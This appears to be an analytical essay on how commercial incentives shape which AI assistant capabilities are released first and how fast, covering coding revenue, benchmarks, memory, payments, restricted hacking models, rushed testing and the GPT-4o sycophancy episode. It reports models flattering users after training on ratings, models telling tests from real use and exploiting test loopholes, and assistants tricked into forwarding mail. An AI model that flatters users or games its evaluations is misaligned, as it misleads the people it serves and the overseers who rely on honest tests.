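The companies may not have planned this order. According to Siegler, OpenAI was busy with consumer products and slow to see how big coding would be, while Anthropic found its customers in coding. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

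Existing customers provided much of that growth. By September 2026, the same group of customers was spending about $900 on Claude for every $100 it had spent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Once a business has built an agent into the way it tests and releases software, replacing it takes work. PitchBook (2026) argues that this difficulty protects Anthropic better than having the best model, since a lead in test scores lasts only six to twelve months. PitchBook gives Claude Code 54% of the business market for coding. The figure comes from a survey of 495 US decision-makers by Menlo Ventures. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic.

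### From code to office work to errands

Demand for AI coding tools may not keep growing as fast as it has. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and then rose by a little under half in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to its limit.

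Customers have also started to object to their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an entrepreneur who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Anthropic claims that its Claude Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which should help it keep some of those customers.

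A company in this position has good reason to apply what it learned from coding to other kinds of work. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates office software for people who don't program. The company told investors that Cowork gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. But Cowork users spend much less. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who don't write code bring in under $75 a month each on average.

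OpenAI made a similar move in February with Frontier, a system that lets large companies create and manage "AI coworkers". AI Central's *From Chatbot to Coworker* lists Uber, State Farm and Intuit among the first customers. Consumer assistants followed from May. Broadly, AI companies went first to the customers who would pay the most and then, as agents became cheaper and more reliable, to those who would pay less.

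### What people actually ask for

Coding would have been among the last capabilities released if the number of requests had decided the order. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied consumer use with data from OpenAI, where several of its authors worked. It used a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose so that no person had to read them.

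The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. About 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, such as a workout plan or help with homework, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Requests for information grew from 14% to 24%, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. Programming accounted for only 4.2%.

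The 4.2% understates demand for coding, because programmers often use specialised tools that the study didn't cover. A count of messages also gives a question about pasta the same weight as a request to repair a payroll system. Even so, coding became the first large business for agents despite its small share of messages, so the most common chatbot requests are a poor guide to what companies will build next.

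The June 2026 Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) used a language model to sort conversations with Claude into more than 30 categories by what each one produced. In chat and Cowork, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% produced documents and reports, and 11% produced guidance. About a sixth produced code or other technical work, but this excludes Claude Code.

Companies have a reason to sell expensive capabilities to businesses first, since the customers who need the most computing are often those who can pay for it. Among work conversations, those about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. An app therefore takes at least fifteen times as much computing as an explanation. Tasks that belong to better-paid jobs also tended to use more tokens. Marketing managers, for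 instance, earn roughly twice as much per hour as editors, and conversations about their kind of work used about 2.5 times as many tokens. There are big exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

Anthropic also found that people delegate more in some products than in others. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one contained a single human instruction. Claude Code more often runs on Anthropic's stronger models, but a smaller gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. The users may also differ, since programmers may be more comfortable handing work over. Still, the result suggests that a company can sometimes bring a new capability to market by building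 a different product around a model it already has.

### What companies test their agents on

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared what agents are tested on with the work people do. They collected 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) containing 72,342 tasks. They then used a language model to match a sample of the tasks with an official US database of 1,016 occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

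The benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs. Wang and colleagues estimate that managers do 88% of their work digitally, but only 1.4% of the tasks concern management. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3% of the tasks. The researchers suggest that convenience explains this pattern better than economic value does, because benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and "easily verifiable rewards".

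They also found very few tasks that involve dealing with other people, which is a large part of a personal assistant's job. An assistant that reschedules a dinner has to notice if a guest sounds reluctant, and no simple program can check whether it noticed.

The number of public test tasks is only a rough measure of effort, because AI companies keep many of their own tests secret. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that better software skills can help agents with other kinds of work. A bookkeeping agent, for example, can write a short program to add up invoices. Still, the study fits the idea that AI improves fastest at work where success is easy to check, even if other work matters more.

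A study of scientists hints at the same thing. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions with Claude and found that 33.7% concerned data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. In an accompanying survey, scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. This is fairly weak evidence, because the gap between the share of sessions and the share of working time is only six percentage points and laboratory work is hard to hand to a chatbot.

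### Memory, voice, shopping and payments

Memory reached the market early even though no test can show whether an assistant remembered the right things. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to all of a user's past conversations in April 2025. In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches with the user's permission. AI Central observes that OpenAI and Anthropic can build smarter models, but Google already holds this data.

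Memory needs only a few extra tokens, it can help in any conversation, and most of its mistakes are mild. If ChatGPT suggests a steakhouse to someone who gave up meat last month, the person corrects it and moves on. So a capability doesn't have to be easy to check if its errors do little harm. Memory also makes users less likely to leave, which benefits the seller even if nobody pays for it separately. The main harm is loss of privacy, and users can rarely trace that to one company's product and hold the company liable.

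Voice had a head start because Siri and Alexa already used it. Engineers can check speech recognition by comparing the software's transcript with what the person said, and if the assistant gets a spoken request wrong, the user can repeat it. OpenAI released voice in ChatGPT to paying users in September 2023 and to everyone two months later.

OpenAI was much more cautious about copying a particular person's voice. In March 2024 it described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate someone from a 15-second recording, but limited access to a small group of partners because of the risk of impersonation. Fraudsters could use such a model to harm people who may never have been OpenAI's customers, such as the person whose voice they copy and the relative they trick into sending money. OpenAI's caution did not keep voice copying off the market, because a start-up, ElevenLabs, had been selling it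 since 2023.

Whether a company builds shopping tools depends on how it earns money. Meta and OpenAI saw a chance to take a fee or sell advertising. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* noted that Anthropic, which gets about 80% of its business from companies, had declined to build such tools. EMARKETER expected only 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT, so Anthropic also had far fewer potential shoppers.

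Companies generally released product search before purchasing. OpenAI added product recommendations to ChatGPT in April 2025 and a checkout five months later. Muse and Dots ask before they buy anything because a wrong purchase costs money, while a poor recommendation wastes a few minutes. In June 2026, WeChat Pay introduced a card in China for AI agents that is separate from the user's main account and has a spending limit. The limit caps any loss, but the user must still approve each payment, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026).

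Assistants that need the user's approval for each purchase often read mail without it. A wrong payment appears on a bank statement as an exact sum, and the customer demands it back from the shop, the bank or the assistant's seller. If an assistant reads a private message unnecessarily, the user probably never finds out. The assistant's seller can expect to bear more of the cost of a wrong payment, so it has more reason to prevent one. Confirming purchases also takes little effort, because most people make only a few a week and can approve each with one tap.

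### Why the strongest hacking tools went to selected users

Advanced hacking ability looks like something AI companies would sell as soon as they had it. A bank will pay a great deal to find a flaw in its systems before criminals do. Success is easy to check, because an attack on a test system either gets in or doesn't. The skill also builds on coding ability, which the companies were already training.

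Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited access to their models' advanced cybersecurity abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, only to selected technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which roughly means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI sells Astra to the public, but that version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported at the time that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full abilities.

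The likely harm explains the difference. A customer could use such a model to attack a hospital that has never dealt with Anthropic or OpenAI. Sellers usually have little reason to care about harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality, but they bear a large share of the expected harm when it is both huge and easy to trace. If criminals used a famous model to shut down a hospital, its developer could expect lawsuits, government hearings and perhaps new laws.

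Restricting access also costs less than it might seem, since the customers who keep access include banks, cloud providers and security firms, which are among those who would pay the most anyway. People at both companies may well have acted out of concern for the public, but the restrictions are weak evidence of what either company would do if caution cost it most of its revenue.

AI companies have taken a similar approach to some biological knowledge, selling the product while trying to remove the dangerous part. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

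Limits of this kind give defenders some time to repair their systems, but only until another company releases a similar model without such limits. Siegler judged in the summer of 2026 that Chinese models anyone can download were nearly as good as the best American ones, at a fraction of the price. People can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its maker cannot recall it.

### When the more profitable product does more harm

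Most decisions about assistants involve smaller harms that are harder to trace, so the seller bears less of the cost. The following example compares an assistant that reads everything in the user's accounts and acts freely with one that asks before each step. The numbers are invented and are in dollars per user per month. One simplifying assumption is that the seller can charge each user exactly what the assistant is worth to them.

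| | Reads everything | Asks before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| Running cost | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Expected harm to everyone | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Part of that harm the seller pays for | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Seller's gain | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Society's gain | −$1.00 | $1.50 |

The seller subtracts only its own share of the harm, so it earns $3 from the assistant that reads everything ($6 − $2 − $1). Society bears all of the harm and loses $1 ($6 − $2 − $5). The assistant that asks before each step yields $1.50 on either calculation. A company that wants the largest profit will therefore sell the version that reads everything, although society would be better off if nobody sold it.

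If the harm fell entirely on users and they understood the risk, they would pay less than $6 and the seller would lose its advantage. The problem is worst when the harm falls on other people, such as friends whose messages the assistant reads, or when users can't judge the risk before they buy.

If the seller had to pay for more than $2.50 of the harm, half of the total, the assistant that asks would be more profitable. Better design could also make it more profitable. If the cautious version interrupted people less and its value rose above $5.50, with no increase in harm, the seller would prefer it without any new law.

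The $2 that users lose from constant questions is a guess, but they clearly lose something. Agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

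### Useful AI that markets may neglect

Companies can also fail to build things that would do a lot of good. According to the economic theory of directed technical change, inventors work on whatever promises the most profit, so prices and market size influence which technologies exist. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied this idea to AI in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019).

Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish AI that takes over workers' tasks from AI that creates new tasks in which workers are more productive. A company will automate a job if the machine costs less than the wage. But the worker who loses the job may be unemployed for months or end up in a worse job, so society gains less from the change than the company does. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that US taxes favour spending on equipment over wages. Both effects make automation more profitable than it should be, so companies may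 automate even where the machine is barely better than the person it replaces.

Early choices can then become hard to reverse. Researchers build on methods that already work and make money, so neglected fields fall further behind. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest two such fields: education, where software could show teachers in real time which pupils need what kind of help, and healthcare, where AI could let nurses do more diagnosis and treatment. They concede that they lack definitive evidence that companies are building the wrong kind of AI, but argue that the way markets reward invention doesn't guarantee the right mix.

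Coding fits part of this account. Profits from coding pay for better coding agents, and the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied are concentrated in coding. The part about automation fits less well, because programmers have also used these agents to take on work they could not have done before.

Several proposals try to change which capabilities arrive first. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues argued in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) that governments and funders should speed up technologies that reduce risks relative to those that increase them. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes specific suggestions for AI, such as having funders pay for the data and marking schemes that companies need to train models for protective tasks like forecasting dangers or helping countries negotiate. This would give these neglected tasks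 some of the advantage that programming got from tests.

Governments could also promise to buy a tool before it exists. In 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which drug companies had little commercial reason to supply. A similar promise might reward the first company whose agent safely repairs a set number of flaws in hospital software. But the buyer would need to define a safe repair in advance, and officials are not obviously better than companies at guessing which tools will be useful. Criminals can also use a system that finds flaws in hospital software.

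The opposing view is that consumer demand already spreads useful AI widely and cheaply. People began using ChatGPT as a tutor without a government programme. Tutoring and teaching now account for about a tenth of its messages, and most of its users pay nothing. Google made Gmail's AI drafting tools free in January. Competition for consumers also pushes companies to cut the cost of running their models, which makes those models cheaper for schools and charities.

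Some evidence suggests that AI tools bring their users large benefits. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans to choose between keeping their AI tools for a month and giving them up for various sums of money. From the answers, they estimated that the tools were worth at least $97 billion to US users in 2024, beyond what they paid, which was many times OpenAI's revenue for the year.

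The estimate supports the case for consumer markets because it suggests that users keep most of the value. It can also be used to argue Acemoglu and Restrepo's side, because a company that captures only a small part of the benefit it creates will invest less than that benefit justifies, unless investors are willing to fund years of losses, as with Muse.

Consumer demand is most effective at bringing a capability to market when the person who chooses the tool is also the one who benefits. For example, a student who wants help with algebra can open ChatGPT. There would be weaker demand for a tool that found and fixed flaws in free software, because it would protect millions of people who have never heard of the software, and almost none of them would think to pay for it.

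## What sets the speed at which assistants are released?

A release date depends on how much a company expects to lose by waiting, and on whether it has a working product and enough computers to run it. Apple announced a more capable Siri in June 2024 and released it in September 2026. By then Instinct, a start-up with 11 employees, had an assistant that could rebook a conflicting flight or register a child for a football team, which the new Siri could not do, according to Hindustan Times' *Apple finally built a smarter Siri*. A shortage of money can't explain why Apple was behind, because it has more than almost any other company.

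### Why companies hurry

When switching assistants is hard, a company has a reason to sign people up before its rivals do. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, sees this difficulty as Apple's main danger. Rivals' agents are already collecting people's financial details, preferences and account permissions, and he expects those people to become harder to win over, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

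Better technology gives a company only a short head start. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median stay at the top of its index of model capability was about seven weeks, so a four-week delay would use up more than half of a typical lead. Rivals can also copy assistants quickly. Instinct runs on a Chinese model that anyone can download, and Dots resemble Muse so closely that OpenAI's own chief financial officer mistakenly called them Muse in an interview, as *OpenAI’s Dots explained* in The Indian Express noted. A company that can't stay ahead on quality for long has to sign people up while it is ahead.

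Investors often reward a launch. Google's share price rose sharply after it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, according to PPC Land, and Meta's did the same after the launch of Muse. Instinct was worth $2.5 billion within months of its first release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that OpenAI is better off without pressure from public shareholders for now. At the launch of Dots, he defended the decision to delay selling shares to the public, saying it would be unwise to be a newly listed company while the industry was changing so fundamentally, Al Bayan reported.

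An early launch doesn't guarantee that customers will stay. Muse was still the most popular app in Apple's App Store a month after its release, whereas OpenAI's video app, Sora, held first place for only a few days even though OpenAI promoted it inside ChatGPT, according to Siegler.

### What a four-week delay costs

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100,000 people a day would sign up for a new assistant and a quarter of them would stay. If the company postpones the launch by 28 days to do more testing, it misses 2.8 million sign-ups and loses 700,000 lasting users. If each would have earned it $12 a year after running costs, the delay costs $8.4 million a year.

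The assumed sign-up rate is, if anything, low for a big company. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, or 200,000 times a day. The assumption that everyone who can't sign up today is lost for good is more doubtful, because many would sign up a month later.

| Assumptions | Lasting users lost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
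| The example above | 700,000 | $8.4 million |
| The same, but four in five of those users join after the delay | 140,000 | $1.7 million |
| 200,000 sign-ups a day, as with Muse; nobody joins later | 1.4 million | $16.8 million |
| The same, with each user worth $100 a year | 1.4 million | $140 million |

Executives who expect one assistant to take most of the market will think the rows near the bottom of the table describe their company. They may be too pessimistic, since chatbots have tended to gain users even after a rival's launch. If most people are willing to try a second assistant, the second row is more accurate, and a company loses little by testing for another month.

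Delaying a release makes financial sense for the seller only if it prevents more in expected losses than the $8.4 million it costs. Suppose four more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a serious data leak from 5% to 2%, and a leak would cost the company $200 million in compensation and lost customers. The testing would save an expected $6 million (3% of $200 million). This is less than the cost of the delay, so a company that considers only its first-year profits will launch on time.

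Suppose the leak would also do $300 million of harm to people whom nobody compensates, bringing the total to $500 million. Society's expected saving from waiting is then 3% of that, or $15 million. Society may also lose less than the seller does from waiting, because a customer who goes to a rival still gets an assistant. Users who wait do lose a month of the assistant's help, which could be worth a lot if it is good. Still, a company can easily have a reason to launch when waiting would be better for society as a whole.

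### Computing power and unfinished products

OpenAI gave two plausible reasons for keeping Dots on its more expensive plans at first. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called the assistant "compute-heavy" and said offering it widely would take a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI also told reporters it had used the time to make Dots more reliable with the help of its Pro subscribers, whom it described as eager early adopters.

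The figures suggest that cost alone could have set the date of the cheaper Dots plan, which OpenAI opened at roughly the time it could afford to. In November it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which by OpenAI's own measure costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. Two weeks later the minimum price of Dots fell to a fifth of what it had been.

SpaceXAI sold more use of Grok Bot than it could afford to serve. In the autumn, when the product had about 800,000 paying weekly users, Musk wrote that the cost of running it had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". He was replying to subscribers who had used up their weekly allowance days early, one of whom saw the meter go from 44% to 87% in 24 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High*. Grok's official account said allowances were running out sooner because they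 were smaller, though it also mentioned a fault in the meter.

A company that lacks the computing power to serve new users loses almost nothing by testing its assistant while it waits for more. This may partly describe OpenAI that autumn and Meta outside North America. The incentive to cut testing should be strongest when a company has plenty of computing power and a rival is about to launch.

Security work takes time as well. Developers have to decide which actions an assistant may never take alone, then build and test the controls. OpenAI made Dots ask before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. Meta held Muse back over safety and security concerns. Forlini suggested that privacy law may have slowed Dots in Europe, but OpenAI made them available there on the same day as the $20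 plan.

### Apple's slower path

Apple promised the new Siri for iOS 18, its iPhone software of autumn 2024, and later put it off until 2026, according to 9to5Mac. The release slipped again early in 2026. Bloomberg's sources said Siri sometimes mishandled requests or took too long to handle them, according to eWeek's *New Siri Delayed Again as Apple Preps Broader AI Changes*. Apple had also only just agreed to use Google's Gemini models, after considering its own and Anthropic's.

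Apple's calendar makes such problems worse. Its software teams choose most features of each autumn's release about a year in advance and spend that year building them, according to Gurman's account in TecnoAndroid's *Apple e agenti AI*. If a rival adds an important feature in October, just after Apple has fixed its list, Apple may not include it in a main autumn release until almost two years later. OpenAI and Meta run their assistants in data centres and can change them several times a week. Apple has started to put more into its winter and spring updates, though its employees told Gurman they had noticed little difference in their daily work.

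John Ternus, who became Apple's chief executive in 2026, wants the company to move faster on agents. Infobae's *El CEO de Apple exigiría al jefe de software una estrategia* (2026) cites Gurman's report that Ternus pressed Craig Federighi, the head of software, for a more ambitious plan to turn Siri into an agent. In public, Ternus stresses that people should know what they are giving an agent access to. Apple hopes to introduce its own agent at the end of 2027 at the earliest, according to Business Today's *Apple is developing its own AI agent to control apps*.

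Apple postponed Siri mainly because the software didn't work well enough, and it had advertised the features long before they were ready. Former Apple staff say that the company's attitude to privacy can also slow its products. But the delay doesn't show that Apple is careful and its rivals are reckless, and we can't tell from it whether Apple would hold back a fast, reliable assistant because of a risk to other people.

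Apple is also under less pressure to release quickly. People who use Muse or Dots still buy iPhones, so a late Siri hurts Apple much less at first than a late Muse would have hurt Meta. Apple has some power to delay its rivals, too. Letting ChatGPT operate a Mac used to take four steps, but Apple raised that to 14 in macOS 27.3. Apple presents the change as a security measure, while some AI companies and users consider it a restriction on competition, and it could be both.

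### Testing times at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety-testing time for new models from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources said that testers also had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, but some now had less than a week. One current tester said "It's reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Another person told the Financial Times that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work.

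OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework, which explains how OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them.

OpenAI's reply more or less confirms that testing got shorter, but the reason is less certain. City AM names competition from Google, Meta and xAI. That fits the timing, since OpenAI had no comparable rival when it was testing GPT-4. But OpenAI was also releasing models far more often by 2025. Many were modest improvements, and software can now do in hours some checks that used to take people weeks.

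The late discovery in GPT-4 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation, though. Automation helps most with dangers that testers already know to look for. If people need two months of testing to find a new kind of danger, running existing tests faster won't replace that work. None of this shows that the shorter tests led to any particular harm. The report was also about models, and testing a model is different from testing an assistant with access to someone's email.

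### The "code red" of December 2025

In a memo to OpenAI's staff on 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red to rank internal emergencies. Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted, and it had beaten OpenAI's models on standard tests.

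The memo is better evidence about cause than the testing story, because the order came from the chief executive soon after a release by a rival, Google. Google wasn't the only cause, though. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that OpenAI had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality, after users complained that its GPT-5 model was cold and overcautious.

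Competition can delay one launch while speeding up another. In the memo, Altman postponed work on Pulse, OpenAI's early personal assistant, and on agents for health and shopping. He also postponed advertising, although OpenAI was counting on several of the delayed projects to help it break even by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had a limited number of engineers and computers, and it moved them to the product that Google was threatening.

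Altman also told staff that a new model, due the following week, was already outperforming Gemini. OpenAI must have been working on that model long before the memo, so the emergency can't have moved its release much. The accounts of the memo don't mention a cut in safety testing.

### Dots, three weeks after Muse

Dots came out exactly three weeks after Muse. Al Bayan called it OpenAI's answer to Muse, and the two do compete, but the company can't have taken only three weeks to build an assistant that connects to more than 4,000 apps. In February OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator to work on personal agents, and it had started on Pulse before that.

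Muse may still have affected the final weeks. Forlini's source at OpenAI described long hours and a two-week freeze on nearly all other major launches, so that the company could present everything at its annual developer conference. Dots had several problems in the live demonstrations. OpenAI may have been rushing to catch Meta, but a conference deadline can cause long hours and shaky demonstrations even without a rival.

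OpenAI also showed that it could delay a release. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched Dots on its existing model less than a day after delaying a newer one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Days before the launch, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models. It didn't open Dots to its $20 subscribers at once, as it probably would have if matching Muse had mattered more than anything else. The cost of computing explains this at least as well as caution does.

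### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has a principled argument for releasing products before they are perfect, a practice it calls iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it argued that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. A company should therefore release new systems gradually, with safeguards, to a steadily growing group of people, and correct the systems as it learns. Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adapt. On this view, a company that works in private for five years and then releases something very powerful takes a greater risk than one that releases its systems gradually.

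Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Running a poor test for more weeks may therefore not help much. OpenClaw's enthusiasts also showed the industry early what can go wrong with a personal agent. According to Reuters' *Apple's control-focused model may limit AI growth as Ternus takes over*, the software could expose private financial information on the open internet. Other companies could learn from that before they sold agents to millions of people.

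Public use exposes faults that testers miss because customers run far more errands than testers do. Suppose an assistant makes a certain mistake once in every 10,000 errands. A team that runs 5,000 test errands has only about a 39% chance of seeing it. If 100,000 customers each run ten errands a week, the mistake will happen about 100 times in the first week. With 1,000 customers it will happen about once, which is the argument for releasing to a small group first.

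What the company learns depends on the mistake. If the assistant books dinner for the wrong night, most of the hundred people will notice and complain, and the company can correct the software. In August 2025, for example, users complained loudly about GPT-5's coldness, and OpenAI released a warmer version that November.

If the mistake is instead to copy a line from a private message into an email to someone else, few of the hundred people will ever know. The company may therefore hear nothing for months, and no update can take the emails back. Deliberate theft is worse, because a thief who tricks an assistant into forwarding mail will try to keep it quiet. Iterative deployment works when people can see a fault and someone can undo it, but an assistant with access to mail and money can make many mistakes that people can't see, can't undo, or both.

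The first customers may also be the wrong people to learn from. Al Bayan described OpenAI's higher-paying subscribers as mostly developers. Developers are probably better than most people at spotting a strange permission request, so a fault they avoid could affect many of the people who join later. Customers also complain about what bothers them, so they are much more likely to report that an assistant interrupts too often than that it reads too much of their friends' mail.

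A company can get more out of early release by limiting what the assistant can do until it has a better record. OpenAI does this to some extent. When Dots do research without an assigned task, they can read connected apps but can't send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. A mistake in that mode is much easier to undo, although users are still unlikely to notice if the assistant reads something it didn't need.

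## Does the way an assistant earns money change how it behaves?

A company that sells an assistant can count how often users return, how much they buy, and how many press the thumbs-up button or cancel, but it can't easily measure whether the assistant's advice was good. The counts also follow revenue fairly closely, so companies use them to choose between versions of a product.

The usual method is an A/B test, in which the company gives some users one version of the assistant and others a slightly different version, then compares the counts. Suppose 60% of the people who get version A return the next day, against 61% for version B. With 100 million users, B would bring back a million more people. The company releases B, makes new variants of it and tests again. After twenty rounds the assistant may behave quite differently, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

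Developers can also train a model on users' ratings by making them part of the score in reinforcement learning, the method used to train coding agents on tests. The model then becomes better at getting good ratings.

Training an assistant to earn good ratings and repeat use usually helps the user too, because people tend to rate correct answers highly and go back to tools that work. But someone who asks whether to put a $900 coffee machine on a credit card may enjoy hearing that they deserve it, press thumbs-up and return the next day. A reply about interest payments would probably help them more and get a worse rating. Training on many such ratings can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

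### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This happened at OpenAI in the spring of 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI gave a short explanation within days and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training. OpenAI believes that each change looked useful alone, but that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

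Suppose an honest reply gets 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for how much users like it, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If quality makes up 90% of the total score, the honest reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. At 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Most of OpenAI's checks looked good. The model did well on standard tests of its behaviour and abilities, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert staff who try each model by hand. Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

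The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One person asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also described more worrying behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even if A/B test results were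 good.

### How much return visits counted

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI released, which staff called HH. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

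This fits OpenAI's own account that its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things. It doesn't show that OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot, and the company had already named sycophancy as something to avoid. But by then its product team was closely watching daily and weekly return rates, and OpenAI's release checks still didn't include a test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

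Withdrawing HH only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too "sycophant-y". Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. So a model that Altman considered too flattering was the default again until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some of the cases led to lawsuits. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI and MIT researchers had earlier followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who are already lonely or distressed may use it more.

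GPT-5 flattered people less, and mental health specialists who tested it considered it safer. In October 2025, when OpenAI declared its "code orange", Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI defends this kind of target by saying that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is probably true of most visits, but a count of visits doesn't distinguish them from visits by people who come back for praise.

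### Why flattering answers win comparisons

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often models flatter people and how flattery affects those people. They first gave 11 models thousands of questions about personal problems. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did.

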